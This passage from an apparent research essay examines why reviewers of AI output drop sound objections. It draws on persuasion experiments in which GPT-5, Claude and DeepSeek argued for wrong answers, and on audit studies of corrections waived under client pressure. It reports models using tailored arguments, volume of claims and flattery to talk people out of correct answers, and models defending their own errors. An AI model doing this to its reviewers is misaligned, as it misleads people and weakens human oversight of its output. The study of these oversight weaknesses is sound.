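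Feedback may also have made some students easier to mislead. Among those who talked to an advisor that had always been right, 67% gave up their correct answer with feedback, compared with 38% without it. The researchers didn't test that comparison separately, but with about 50 students in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At work, a useful model is right most of the time, so reviewers who learn how its past outputs turned out will have good reason to trust it. They may then be more likely to back down when it argues for one of its rare errors.

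Students without feedback did notice some of the false arguments. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet they didn't become more suspicious of the advisor after resisting its false arguments. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If reviewers behave the same way, catching a model's error won't make them more wary of its later answers unless somebody confirms that it was an error.

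It's also unlikely that the advisor wore the students down. The conversations were short, and students gave their final answers on a form afterward, so they didn't have to keep contradicting anyone. Most of those who switched probably believed the new answer, at least for the moment.

### Models compared with human persuaders

Experiment 4 tested whether a person arguing for the wrong answer would be as successful as GPT-5. The participants were American adults recruited online. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone being advised received feedback. They ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was GPT-5 and 65% when it was a person.

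Those figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's existing answer, so they overstate how often advisors changed people's minds. A fairer comparison uses only disagreements in the first conversation, before the advisor had any record. GPT-5 changed the participant's mind in 83% of these, and human advisors did so in 50%. In the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record helped them little.

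The human advisors may have done badly because they didn't understand the puzzles, and a correct answer is less convincing when the explanation sounds wrong. The researchers assigned them a side at random, and even those given the right side made false statements in 35% of conversations. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of conversations when it had the right side.

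These people were also ordinary participants with no particular reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been assigned. Other quiz takers were paired with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or worked alone.

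People working alone got 70% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans in both directions. When it argued for the wrong answer, roughly a fifth of the answers that would have been right became wrong. Even so, it misled fewer people than the advisors in Experiment 3 did. Paying people for accuracy may have made them more careful, but the questions were also different, since many were general knowledge and some had an absurd wrong option.

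Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions. Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it to wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found that after people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73% before.

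This seems to conflict with Experiment 3, where students resisted false claims but went on trusting the advisor. The easier questions may explain the difference. One asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong", and anyone who heard Claude argue for Lassie could tell that Claude was unreliable. The puzzles Jones and colleagues used rarely made the advisor's unreliability so obvious. Reviewers may be able to judge a model's honesty on the parts of a subject they know thoroughly, but they can't check it the same way on the parts they know less well.

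AI's advantage over human persuaders also depends on the model. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders from the first study when arguing for wrong answers, but did not significantly beat them when arguing for right ones.

Even skilled human persuaders can lose to a model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. Models shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Policy questions have no answer key, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a model talks someone out of a correct objection, but it does show that the models' advantage isn't limited to amateur opponents.

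### Why a conversation may persuade better than a bare claim

The debating study adds to the evidence that models persuade by supplying a lot of information very quickly. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write at human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model lost its advantage over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

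The restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade by providing information, and other tactics might have worked too. But conversations with human persuaders were also more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, which supports the explanation.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A reviewer may take a large number of supporting claims as a sign that the model has a strong case.

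However, the amount of text can't explain Jones and colleagues' results. They told GPT-4.5 to keep its messages under 300 characters, and GPT-5's typical message had 237, or around 40 words, which is shorter than the debaters' replies. One plausible reason may be enough to change someone's answer to a physics puzzle.

A model can also tailor its argument to the person's particular doubt. If a participant correctly says that the pool's level falls because the canoe floats higher without the rock, the model can agree about the canoe but add that the rock now takes up space in the water. That seems to cancel the effect but doesn't, because the rock displaces less water at the bottom of the pool than it did in the canoe. Unlike a one-line hint, which leaves the participant's reasoning intact, this reply keeps most of the reasoning but changes the conclusion.

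Experiment 3 can't show how much such tailoring matters. The hint came with no explanation and no chance to reply, so either difference could account for the gap between 17% and 42%. The experiment needed another group that read a single written explanation and couldn't reply to it. If that explanation had persuaded nearly as many students, the back-and-forth would matter less than hearing a reason.

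The ban on looking things up probably mattered as well. Participants could check the model's argument only against their own memory and reasoning, and the model could produce new arguments faster than they could test them. Liu and colleagues also banned web searches. Reviewers at work can often open the source document or rerun a calculation, which should make them harder to mislead than these participants. But people who check an answer only by asking the model, as Schwartz did, are in much the same position as the students.

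Confident language is a weaker explanation. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "completely" statistically accounted for part of Claude's advantage over humans. But DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. In the debating study, models used fewer of these words than their human opponents and still won.

The evidence for flattery is somewhat stronger. Jones and colleagues used a model to label the tactics in their conversations, after checking its labels against those of human readers. When the advisor's first message included flattery, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, since advisors weren't randomly assigned to flatter, and they may find more to praise in participants who already sound ready to agree. Flattery also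 can't be essential, because GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations on comparable questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

### Who resisted

People who were more confident in the right answer were somewhat harder to persuade. Using data from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an advisor arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the right one, and 60% of those who were 90% confident.

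In the first three experiments, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking also resisted slightly more often. The model's success rate was about four points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. This effect is small compared with the 25-point gap between a conversation and a hint, so choosing reviewers who enjoy effortful thinking would probably help only a little.

Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of them. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", meaning study at university-major or professional level, so the experiments included too few experts to rule out that expertise protects reviewers. The results do suggest that a modest amount of training can help people find the right answer without helping them defend it.

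### Whether true claims persuade better

A model's defence would mostly correct reviewers' mistakes if arguments for true claims were much more convincing than arguments for false ones. Jones and colleagues found that true claims persuaded people more often overall, 81% against 71%, but the difference depended on how confident people were. When people were 50% confident in their answer, true and false claims persuaded them about equally often. At 90% confidence, true claims had an advantage of about 17 points, almost entirely because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. People who were confidently wrong gave way nearly as often as unsure ones.

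In the earlier worked example, the reviewer raises 60 sound objections and 90 mistaken ones. With these estimates, the model's defence does more harm than good for reviewers who are 50% confident if letting an error through is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless rejection. At 90% confidence the threshold is 1.9, so the defence is only somewhat more useful when reviewers are more confident.

True claims had no advantage when students in Experiment 3 saw only hints, so discussion seems to expose at least some bad arguments. Some false positions are also very hard to defend. One question asked when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled it on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it gave up in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, it gave up more often when its side was false, which explains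 part of the advantage for true claims. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although by then the researchers had removed the sourdough question and five others.

In Experiment 4, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment was too small to establish that the gap between true and false claims was really smaller for GPT-5 than for humans, but it would be worrying if better persuaders depended less on their claims being true.

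Liu and colleagues' results look more encouraging. People working alone got 30% of answers wrong, and Claude's arguments for right answers cut that by about 12 percentage points, or roughly 40%. They got the other 70% right, and Claude's arguments for wrong answers cut that by about 15 points, or just over 20%. By this rough calculation, Claude was about twice as persuasive when it argued for the right answer. This fits the finding about confidence, because people can defend the right answer more easily when they know the subject.

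A true correction can also fail because of its wording. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models respond when a user asks for reading material and mentions a false statement as if it were true. In 29% of replies, the models mixed a correction with praise or agreement, often putting the agreement first. In a study with 300 people, these ambiguous corrections sometimes failed to change false beliefs. A model may therefore correctly reject a reviewer's objection and still leave the reviewer thinking the model agreed.

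### How far the results apply to reviewers

The participants in Experiments 1 to 3 were psychology students with no money at stake. GPT-5 also misled American adults in Experiment 4, and Claude misled people who lost money when they answered incorrectly, so the results don't depend entirely on those conditions. But nobody in these studies would have had to explain an error to a client or a patient. Professional reviewers might check more carefully when they are responsible for the result.

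The puzzles also gave people a good reason to doubt themselves. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Giving way to the advisor on such a question may therefore have been reasonable, even for someone whose original answer was right. A reviewer whose firm objections are usually correct has better grounds to keep them, so the 42% figure is probably too high for that person.

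In ordinary use, a model normally isn't instructed to persuade the reviewer, and it may admit a mistake when the reviewer points it out. But a model that made the mistake without being told to may defend it more coherently than one that has to invent reasons for an answer it would otherwise reject. The experiments show what can happen when a model keeps arguing, but not how often models do so in ordinary use.

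Participants may also have been attached to their own quiz answers, which would make them more stubborn than reviewers, who are criticising somebody else's work. But a reviewer may have found a specific error, such as a wrong date, and can point to it throughout the argument. The first difference would make reviewers concede more often than participants and the second less often, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how often real reviewers mistakenly concede. Studies in which people judge a model's own answer, such as the one by Recchia and colleagues, are closer to the reviewer's task.

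Jones and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so the effects may have faded soon afterwards. In the debating study, the models' average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Even a brief change of mind by a reviewer can do damage, because other people may act on the approved output before the reviewer doubts it again.

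## Audit records: how often proposed corrections are dropped

Auditors' files give some evidence of how often professionals drop objections in their ordinary work, which quiz experiments can't measure. The files list the corrections that auditors proposed and whether the company made them. In 2002, auditors at one large accounting firm proposed 458 corrections in a sample of 163 audits. They waived 111 of them (24.2%), or fewer than one per audit, as Joe, Wright and Wright (2011) report in *The impact of client and misstatement characteristics*.

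### Why an older figure is higher

Other researchers often quote a more alarming figure, that auditors waive about half of material errors. *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements* (Braun, 2001) gives this figure and cites *An Examination of Factors Affecting the Decision to Waive Audit Adjustments* (Wright and Wright, 1997). Taken literally, it would mean that auditors routinely broke their professional standards, which don't allow an unqualified opinion on materially wrong accounts.

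But a researcher may count every error above some percentage of profit as material, while the auditor, who also considers the kind of error, may reasonably decide that one of them doesn't matter. The 50% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auditors abandon sound objections. It may also come from a fairly small sample. In a related 1996 study, Wright and Wright analysed 368 adjustments from 186 audits, and if the later figure uses the same data, it covers only the material ones.

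One of the two percentages is also a share of material errors, while the other is a share of all proposed corrections. Auditors waive small corrections more readily than large ones, so if they were waiving half of the material errors in the 1990s, they were probably waiving more than half of all proposed corrections. An earlier version of the 2002 study, *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment*, does describe a "dramatic reduction" compared with previous research, and suggests that auditors had become more cautious after the accounting scandals of the time and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

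Regulators had also begun to challenge the usual excuse that an error was immaterial. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complaining that companies made deliberate errors below a percentage ceiling and then said, "It doesn't matter. It's immaterial." The SEC's staff issued guidance on materiality in August 1999.

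If auditors waived fewer corrections because regulators were watching, many of the earlier waivers were probably avoidable, though not necessarily mistakes. Auditors under scrutiny may have insisted more on all corrections, including ones that didn't matter. They may also have stopped proposing corrections they expected to drop, which would lower the waiver rate even if they were no firmer about the rest.

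### Long-standing clients and repeated corrections

Joe and colleagues found that auditors dropped more corrections for companies they had audited for longer, but found no pattern of favouring these companies. Evidence of favouritism would depend on which corrections the auditors dropped as well as how many, because a manager who wants to report a high profit benefits only when the auditor drops a correction that would reduce it.

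A more innocent explanation is that auditors who have known a company for years can better judge which errors are harmless. The earlier version of the study fits this explanation, because it found more waivers at companies, especially large ones, with strong internal controls (their own checks against error and fraud). But with only 111 waivers, the researchers could easily have missed occasional favours. The finding is only weak evidence for or against rotating audit partners.

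Auditors were also more likely to waive a correction they had proposed before. Waiving it may be sensible if the error is small and stays the same every year. But an auditor who insists on a correction this year may have to explain why it wasn't needed last year, so one concession makes the next one easier. Reviewers who have repeatedly let a model describe estimates as measurements would face the same awkward question when they objected.

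### Which corrections auditors let go

Earlier research summarised by Hatfield and colleagues found that auditors are more likely to waive a correction when it is immaterial, when it would increase profit, when the rules give little guidance and when waiving it carries little risk. They also waive more when the client is small or has an ineffective audit committee. Some of these patterns are reassuring, since auditors should let minor errors go, but it is harder to see why an ineffective audit committee should make an error less important.

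Subjective corrections are easier to drop than factual ones. If a company has recorded an invoice twice, its finance chief has little to argue about. If the dispute is over how many customers will pay their bills, the finance chief can offer a more optimistic estimate, and the auditor can accept it without feeling that they have ignored an error. *Offsetting Misstatements* (Messier and Schmidt, 2018) cites several studies of audit files that found this pattern and attributes it to motivated reasoning, which means seeking and weighing evidence to support a conclusion one already wants. People can do this only as far as they can justify the conclusion, which is easier when the item is subjective.

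Unclear rules also give auditors room to drop a correction. Auditors set a materiality threshold for the financial statements as a whole and a lower one, called performance materiality, for checking individual accounts. Suppose these are 3 million and 2 million, and the auditor finds an error of 2.5 million in one account. Messier and Schmidt report that some practitioners say the error can stay because the statements as a whole aren't materially wrong, while others say the account is materially wrong, so the statements are too. Auditing standards don't clearly settle the matter, so an auditor who wants to avoid a fight has a respectable reason to leave the error uncorrected.

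Auditors may also leave errors uncorrected because they cancel out. If one error overstates profit by 2 million and another understates it by 2 million, total profit is right although two figures are wrong. *The resolution of audit-detected misstatements* (Ruhnke and Schmidt, 2019) found that such offsetting played a key role in decisions at a large German audit firm. Under international standards, offsetting may be appropriate within one account, but an opposite error elsewhere is unlikely to excuse a material error.

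According to the SEC, the American company Waste Management used offsetting to hide about $490 million of expenses and earlier misstatements behind one-time gains. The SEC also sanctioned the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for allowing this.

Several small errors can also add up to a large one. Braun gave hypothetical cases to 155 audit partners and managers, who were more likely to waive several small corrections that were material only in total than one correction that was material by itself. A person who reviews an AI model's report and judges each objection separately could likewise approve it with ten minor errors that together make it misleading.

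### What happened after the waivers

Audits inspected by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, provide better evidence that some waivers were mistakes. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2022) found that waived adjustments were associated with material misstatements, and with more audit work, higher fees and more proposed adjustments the following year. *Mistakes Happen: Should Investors Know?*, a post by the management accountants' association IMA, describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,681 companies inspected between 2005 and 2014.

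The link with misstatements doesn't prove that the waivers caused them. A company with chaotic accounts will probably have more errors of every kind, including some that its auditor waives and some that nobody finds until later. The rise in proposed adjustments may also be partly mechanical. If a company still counts bills that its customers will never pay, the auditor may find the same error again next year.

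The link with earnings targets is harder to explain innocently. Eller College of Management's *Audit Research by Eller Accounting Professor Cited by Forbes* (2020) reports that some waivers brought companies closer to meeting or beating analysts' forecasts. Suppose analysts expect a profit of 50 million, the company reports exactly that, and the auditor proposes cutting it by 500,000. The correction is well below a materiality line of 3 million, but it would turn a met forecast into a missed one. Auditing standards treat that as a reason to take the error more seriously. If auditors waived corrections only because they were unimportant, waivers should be less common near a target.

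Choudhary and colleagues think auditors did the extra work in response to the greater risk that waivers created. An auditor who was convinced that an error was harmless would have little reason to work harder the next year, so some of these auditors may have been worn down rather than persuaded. This is speculative, because the firm's procedures might require extra work after a waiver whatever the auditor thinks.

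*Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (2012) examined errors from 2003 to 2006 and found that auditors were less likely to let managers waive material errors when audit fees were higher. High fees could make auditors reluctant to lose a client, but the companies that pay them also tend to be prominent, and a failed audit of a prominent company would do more damage to the audit firm's reputation.

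### What partners say about material errors

Most proposed corrections concern immaterial errors, so researchers also asked audit partners about material ones. For *Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution*, Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues surveyed 462 partners and interviewed 24 people, including partners, finance chiefs and audit committee members. Partners reported finding material misstatements in about 9% of audits of public companies and 15% of audits of private ones. They often relied on their rapport with management to resolve these, and they brought in the audit committee and their firm's national office. A reviewer of AI output often has no equivalent of that committee or office to turn to.

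Partners also said they used qualitative factors, meaning considerations other than size, to waive some material misstatements. Levitt had wanted auditors to consider such factors so that they would catch small but important errors. But according to research that Messier and Schmidt cite, auditors are more likely to consider factors that make an error seem minor than factors that make it seem serious. An organisation that tells AI reviewers to "use judgement about severity" may get the same result.

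The survey shows how partners describe their own decisions, and few people would say that they gave in. Partners who cite "qualitative factors" may be accurately describing a good decision, or they may be using the phrase to make a bad one sound better.

### What audit files leave out

*Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?* (Luo, 2011) uses DeAngelo's standard definition of audit quality, the probability that an auditor both finds a misstatement and reports it. In the worked example at the start, the reviewer objected to 60 of 100 wrong outputs and kept 36 of those objections, so the combined probability was 36%. Waiver rates measure only the second step, so an auditor who finds almost nothing can still have a low waiver rate.

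The files also omit some of the errors that auditors find. Luo explains that auditors document errors only above a "posting threshold", and the ten Chinese audit firms in the study set lower thresholds, relative to a company's assets, for large and risky clients. These differences can distort comparisons of waiver rates. Suppose that in each of two audits, the auditors find 5 large errors and 10 small ones, insist on correcting the large ones and waive the rest. The waiver rate is 0% if the file includes only the large errors and 67% if it includes all 15, although the auditors behaved identically.

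Some waivers in the files were not concessions. The auditor may have listed an error, judged it trivial and moved on without hearing any argument, or may have planned to waive it from the start, as in the bargaining tactic that Hatfield and colleagues studied. In other cases the company may have produced a contract showing that the auditor was wrong. We can't distinguish these cases from one in which the auditor was right and gave way using only a list of amounts marked "waived".

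### What records of AI review would need

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers back down too easily could keep better records than auditors do, because the exchange with the model is already in writing. Reviewers would record every objection, however minor, before seeing the model's defence, and say how serious the error would be and how sure they are. The record would also include the full defence and the final decision. If a reviewer dropped an objection, the record should show whether they decided they were wrong or thought the error was too small to matter. It should also note when they settled for a partial correction.

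The later outcome is the most useful part of the record and the hardest to obtain. Relying on complaints would miss most errors, so someone has to check a random sample of the objections reviewers dropped and of those they kept, ideally without knowing which is which.

Suppose reviewers raise 400 objections, drop 160 and keep 240. An expert checks 40 from each group and finds that 10 of the dropped objections and 30 of the kept ones were sound. Scaling these counts up to the full groups gives the estimates below.

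| | Sound | Mistaken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Kept | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

Reviewers dropped 40% of their objections overall, but only 18% of the sound ones, compared with 67% of the mistaken ones. By the earlier formula, their concessions do net harm only if passing an error is more than three times as bad as a needless rejection (120/40). These estimates are rough because the sample of 40 is small. The true number of sound objections dropped could easily be from about 23 to 64.

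The organisation still wouldn't know how many of those objections reviewers dropped because of the model's defence, since people also reconsider on their own. It could find out by withholding the defence for a random share of objections, asking the reviewer to look again, and comparing how often reviewers drop objections with and without the defence. Audit researchers can't do this with old files, because the finance chief has already replied.

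## Experiments on auditors under pressure from clients

In an experiment, researchers can invent a company and vary what its finance chief says. If two groups of auditors see the same error and the group that gets a hostile reply asks for smaller corrections, the reply is the likely cause. Most of these experiments test whether auditors drop corrections because of motivated reasoning.

### How motivated reasoning works

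Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Auditors often have both, because they want their opinion to be correct and also hope the client's figure will be acceptable.

In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal adopt the answer they want only if they can build a case that they think would persuade a "dispassionate observer". They search their memory for facts and rules that support that answer, and sometimes combine these into new arguments. If they don't find enough support, they have to accept the unwelcome answer. They feel objective throughout because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

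A finance chief might tell an auditor that customers who owe 4 million are slow to pay but financially sound. An auditor who hopes to accept this may remember a customer who paid a year late but in full, and may interpret the rule on doubtful debts leniently. An auditor without that hope might instead remember two customers who went bankrupt, and all these memories may be accurate.

The theory predicts more concessions where the standard is vague, because reasons to concede are easier to find there. Kunda cites a study in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones. The tendency weakened when they had to use a specific definition of the trait.

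Kunda also reviewed evidence that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgement to others. In experiments by Tetlock, telling people they would have to do this helped only if they were told before they saw the information, and made no difference if they were told afterwards, just before they gave their judgement. An organisation that plans to ask people reviewing AI output for their reasons should therefore tell them so before they read the model's defence. But the people in those studies had no preferred answer, so the warning may have less effect on a reviewer who already wants to approve the output.

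Critics in the 1970s argued that people who seem to reach a conclusion because they want it may instead find it plausible given what they already believe. An auditor, for example, might treat a finance chief's confidence as evidence that a figure is right. Experiments can partly rule this out by using pressure that carries no information about the accounts, such as the size of the client.

### Two errors that partly cancel out

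Messier and Schmidt gave a case of this kind to 143 qualified German auditors with an average of 14.5 years' experience. The auditors had to imagine being the partner in charge of auditing Multiple Industrial Holdings, a listed company with a reported operating profit of €8.04 million. The materiality threshold was €400,000 for the financial statements as a whole and €200,000 for individual accounts.

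In the basic version, the audit team had found two errors. The company had valued an office building €704,000 too low because it assumed that rents would stay the same when the leases ran out, although market rents had risen substantially. It had also valued another asset €824,000 too high. Some auditors were told that this asset was a second building, whose valuation ignored the risk of losing rent, while others were told it was an overdue bill that a customer would probably not pay in full. Each error exceeded the higher materiality line, but correcting both would cut profit by only €120,000.

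The location of the second error mattered because offsetting errors is more acceptable under auditing standards within one account than between accounts, and the auditors knew this. On a scale from 1 (fully consistent with the standards) to 9 (fully inconsistent), they rated offsetting within an account at 4.4 and between accounts at 7.4.

In the version without pressure, the company was a mid-sized client that would take up less than 5% of the partner's time, and its finance chief was happy to make any correction the auditor considered sensible. In the version with pressure, the company was one of the audit firm's largest clients and would take up about 25% of the partner's time. Its top managers would lose a considerable part of their bonus if profit fell below €8 million, and the correction would put profit €80,000 below that threshold. The finance chief and chief accountant called the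 errors "minor issues". They said they had thought of the company as a valued client and added, "We sincerely hope that you do not give us reason to suspect otherwise."

A third version kept the pressure but changed the size of the errors, so that correcting both would cut profit by €380,000. That amount is between the two materiality lines, and the corrections would leave profit €340,000 short of the bonus threshold.

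| Pressure and size of correction | Location of errors | Auditors | Required full correction | Denied the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, €120,000 | Same account | 25 | 68% | no threshold |
| None, €120,000 | Different accounts | 23 | 96% | no threshold |
| Pressure, €120,000 | Same account | 25 | 68% | 68% |
| Pressure, €120,000 | Different accounts | 23 | 74% | 78% |
| Pressure, €380,000 | Same account | 23 | 70% | 74% |
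| Pressure, €380,000 | Different accounts | 24 | 75% | 92% |

When the smaller pair of errors lay in different accounts, pressure lowered the share of auditors who required full correction from 96% (22 of 23) to 74% (17 of 23). The result was statistically significant in a one-sided test, meaning the researchers tested only for the drop they had predicted, but a difference of five auditors is a small basis for a general claim.

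The auditors under pressure had more reason to insist on a correction, because auditing standards treat an error as more serious if it lets managers collect a bonus. But the two versions differed in the client's importance, the managers' attitude and the bonus threshold, so the comparison can't show which of these made auditors give way.

The results fit the prediction about vague standards less well than they might seem to. Pressure made no difference when both errors were in the same account, where the rules were most permissive. Messier and Schmidt had predicted this, reasoning that offsetting is acceptable there anyway, and about a third of the auditors let errors stand without any pressure. But the theory could equally have predicted that pressure would have an effect, since the rules gave the other two thirds an excuse to let the errors stand, and they didn't use it when the client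 pressed them. The experiment does suggest that some auditors will get round a rule they understand quite well. Under the standard, offsetting a material error is only "unlikely" to be acceptable, which leaves room for exceptions.

Some auditors accepted a partial correction but still required enough to deny the bonus. With the larger correction and errors in different accounts, 18 of the 24 auditors required full correction and 22 denied the bonus, so four settled for a smaller cut that still took profit below the threshold. A reviewer who accepts a partial correction from a model could similarly ask whether the remaining error could still change what a reader decides.

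Even under pressure, 68 of 95 auditors (72%) required full correction. However, they were answering a questionnaire, where it is easier to insist on a correction than when facing a finance chief in person.

### Why experience may help without pressure and hurt with it

The most surprising result was that, among the auditors under pressure, those with more experience were less likely to deny the managers their bonus. Of the 32 auditors with up to ten years' experience, 30 denied it, compared with 37 of the 49 with 11 to 20 years and 7 of the 14 with more than 20 years.

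Messier and Schmidt estimated that each additional year of experience raised an auditor's odds of requiring full correction by 18% when there was no pressure from the client and lowered them by 15% when there was. (The odds are the chance of requiring full correction divided by the chance of not requiring it.) These changes compound over time. By these estimates, if an auditor had an 80% chance of requiring full correction, ten more years of experience would raise it to about 95% without pressure and lower it to about 44% with pressure.

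The researchers suggest that experience helps auditors reach whatever goal they have. An experienced auditor knows more precedents, exceptions and readings of the standards, which helps them find the right answer but also defend a convenient one. Senior auditors also have more to lose, since partners benefit most when the firm keeps a client. When the errors were in different accounts, 62% of partners denied the bonus, compared with 94% of other auditors. Partners tend to have long experience, so it is hard to separate the effect of knowing more from that of having more at stake.

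When the client didn't object, veterans waived fewer corrections than less experienced auditors did. This counts against the kinder explanation that veterans know a 1% shortfall rarely matters to anyone, since they would then have waived more corrections in that case too.

The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern, and not all their evidence supports it. Years of experience with listed companies, which they measured separately, made auditors *more* likely to deny the bonus in three of the four versions with pressure. In a follow-up, 31 auditors read about the same hostile managers but not about the client's importance. When the errors were in different accounts, 13 of 16 auditors (81%) required full correction, which is between the two results in the main experiment. Under this milder pressure, each year of experience lowered the odds of full correction by only 2%.

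Messier and Schmidt describe the follow-up as similar to the main result, but 2% a year is close to no effect. Perhaps experienced auditors give way mainly to clients who matter to the firm, or perhaps the original estimate was too high. A 1998 experiment by Haynes, Jenkins and Nutt, which Messier and Schmidt cite, gives some independent support for the original pattern. In that experiment, more experienced auditors sided with the client more, provided the case made the client's wishes obvious.

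### Bending the meaning of a rule

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, tested more directly whether auditors adjust their reading of a rule to fit the answer they want. Their case depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated", and they varied which of two accounting standards applied. Answering yes justified an aggressive treatment, one that flatters the company, under one standard and a conservative treatment under the other.

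They also varied engagement risk, the danger that an audit will harm the audit firm, for example through a lawsuit. At moderate risk, auditors allowed the aggressive treatment and interpreted "reasonably estimated" in whichever way supported it. At high risk, they required the conservative treatment and interpreted the phrase to support that instead. If the auditors had decided whether the amount could be estimated before applying the standard, the choice of standard wouldn't have affected that decision.

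The same habits seen in auditors could make reviews of AI output stricter or laxer, even if the written criteria stay the same. For example, a hospital might tell reviewers to reject AI-written patient summaries with "significant omissions". Under that rule, a reviewer who expects a complaint may call a missing allergy test significant, while one who expects no consequences may decide that the doctor would have checked anyway.

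Precise rules seem to help most where oversight is weak. In Ng and Tan's *Effects of authoritative guidance availability and audit committee effectiveness on auditors' judgments* (2003), auditors predicted the outcome of a negotiation over a correction that affected whether the company met analysts' forecasts. Official guidance made more difference to their predictions when the company lacked an effective audit committee. People who review AI output often lack such support, so they may benefit more than auditors do from criteria that specify exactly which errors they must not let through. However, the study measured the outcomes auditors expected, not the outcomes of real negotiations.

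### Important clients, trusted clients and friendly ones

Messier and Schmidt summarise two other experiments on pressure. Ng and Tan (2007) found that auditors were less inclined to require a correction after the client expressed concern about its consequences. Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde (2011) found that auditors asked for smaller corrections when an important client also resisted. Like Messier and Schmidt's main experiment, the 2011 study combined importance with resistance, so it can't show whether a client's importance alone affects the corrections auditors ask for.

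In *The Effects of Auditors' Trust in Client Management on Auditors' Judgments* (Kerler, 2005), auditors judged whether a client's preferred way of recording revenue was acceptable. The client's financial importance didn't affect their judgment, but auditors who trusted its managers more felt more committed to supporting the client's method, and those who felt more committed found the method more acceptable. In a separate experiment with 89 auditors, Kerler found that auditors trusted managers more when past audits had been satisfying, and that those with more trust saw less risk of fraud.

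In *Prompting the Benefit of the Doubt*, researchers paid participants to play auditors and the reporters who prepared the figures, and let some pairs form what they call a "modest but friendly" bond. Even this slight bond affected the corrections that auditors required when the evidence left some uncertainty about the error. But auditors also left part of the error uncorrected when they knew its size for certain, so uncertainty isn't the only reason people go easy on each other.

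These results suggest that money matters less than critics of auditors usually claim. Steven Salterio, an accounting researcher, says in Smith School of Business' *Auditor’s Dilemma*, "I’ve never met an auditor who wants to be bribed". He worries instead about auditors who identify with the client's managers.

### When pressure backfires

*The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure* (Koch and Salterio, 2017) reports an experiment on 144 German auditors who had been signing audit opinions for at least four years. The company in the case had used aggressive accounting and was discussing a merger. In the implicit-pressure version, its managers asked the auditor to consider the corrections in light of the merger talks. In the explicit-pressure version, they said the auditor should waive any further changes and that the auditor's future with the company depended on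 the talks succeeding.

The auditors asked for smaller corrections when they felt more affinity with the client, and also when the pressure was explicit. An earlier paper on the research, *Effects of Client Pressure and Audit Firm Management Control Systems* (Salterio and Koch, 2015), reports that affinity increased when managers stressed the interests they shared with the auditor, and when the audit firm stressed the quality of its service to clients.

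But auditors who perceived the pressure as intense asked for *larger* corrections. Koch and Salterio attribute this to a limit Kunda described, which is that people accept a convenient conclusion only while they can see themselves as reasonable. An auditor who notices a threat can no longer pretend the decision is purely professional. According to Smith School of Business, auditors pushed back when they felt the pressure compromised their image of themselves as independent.

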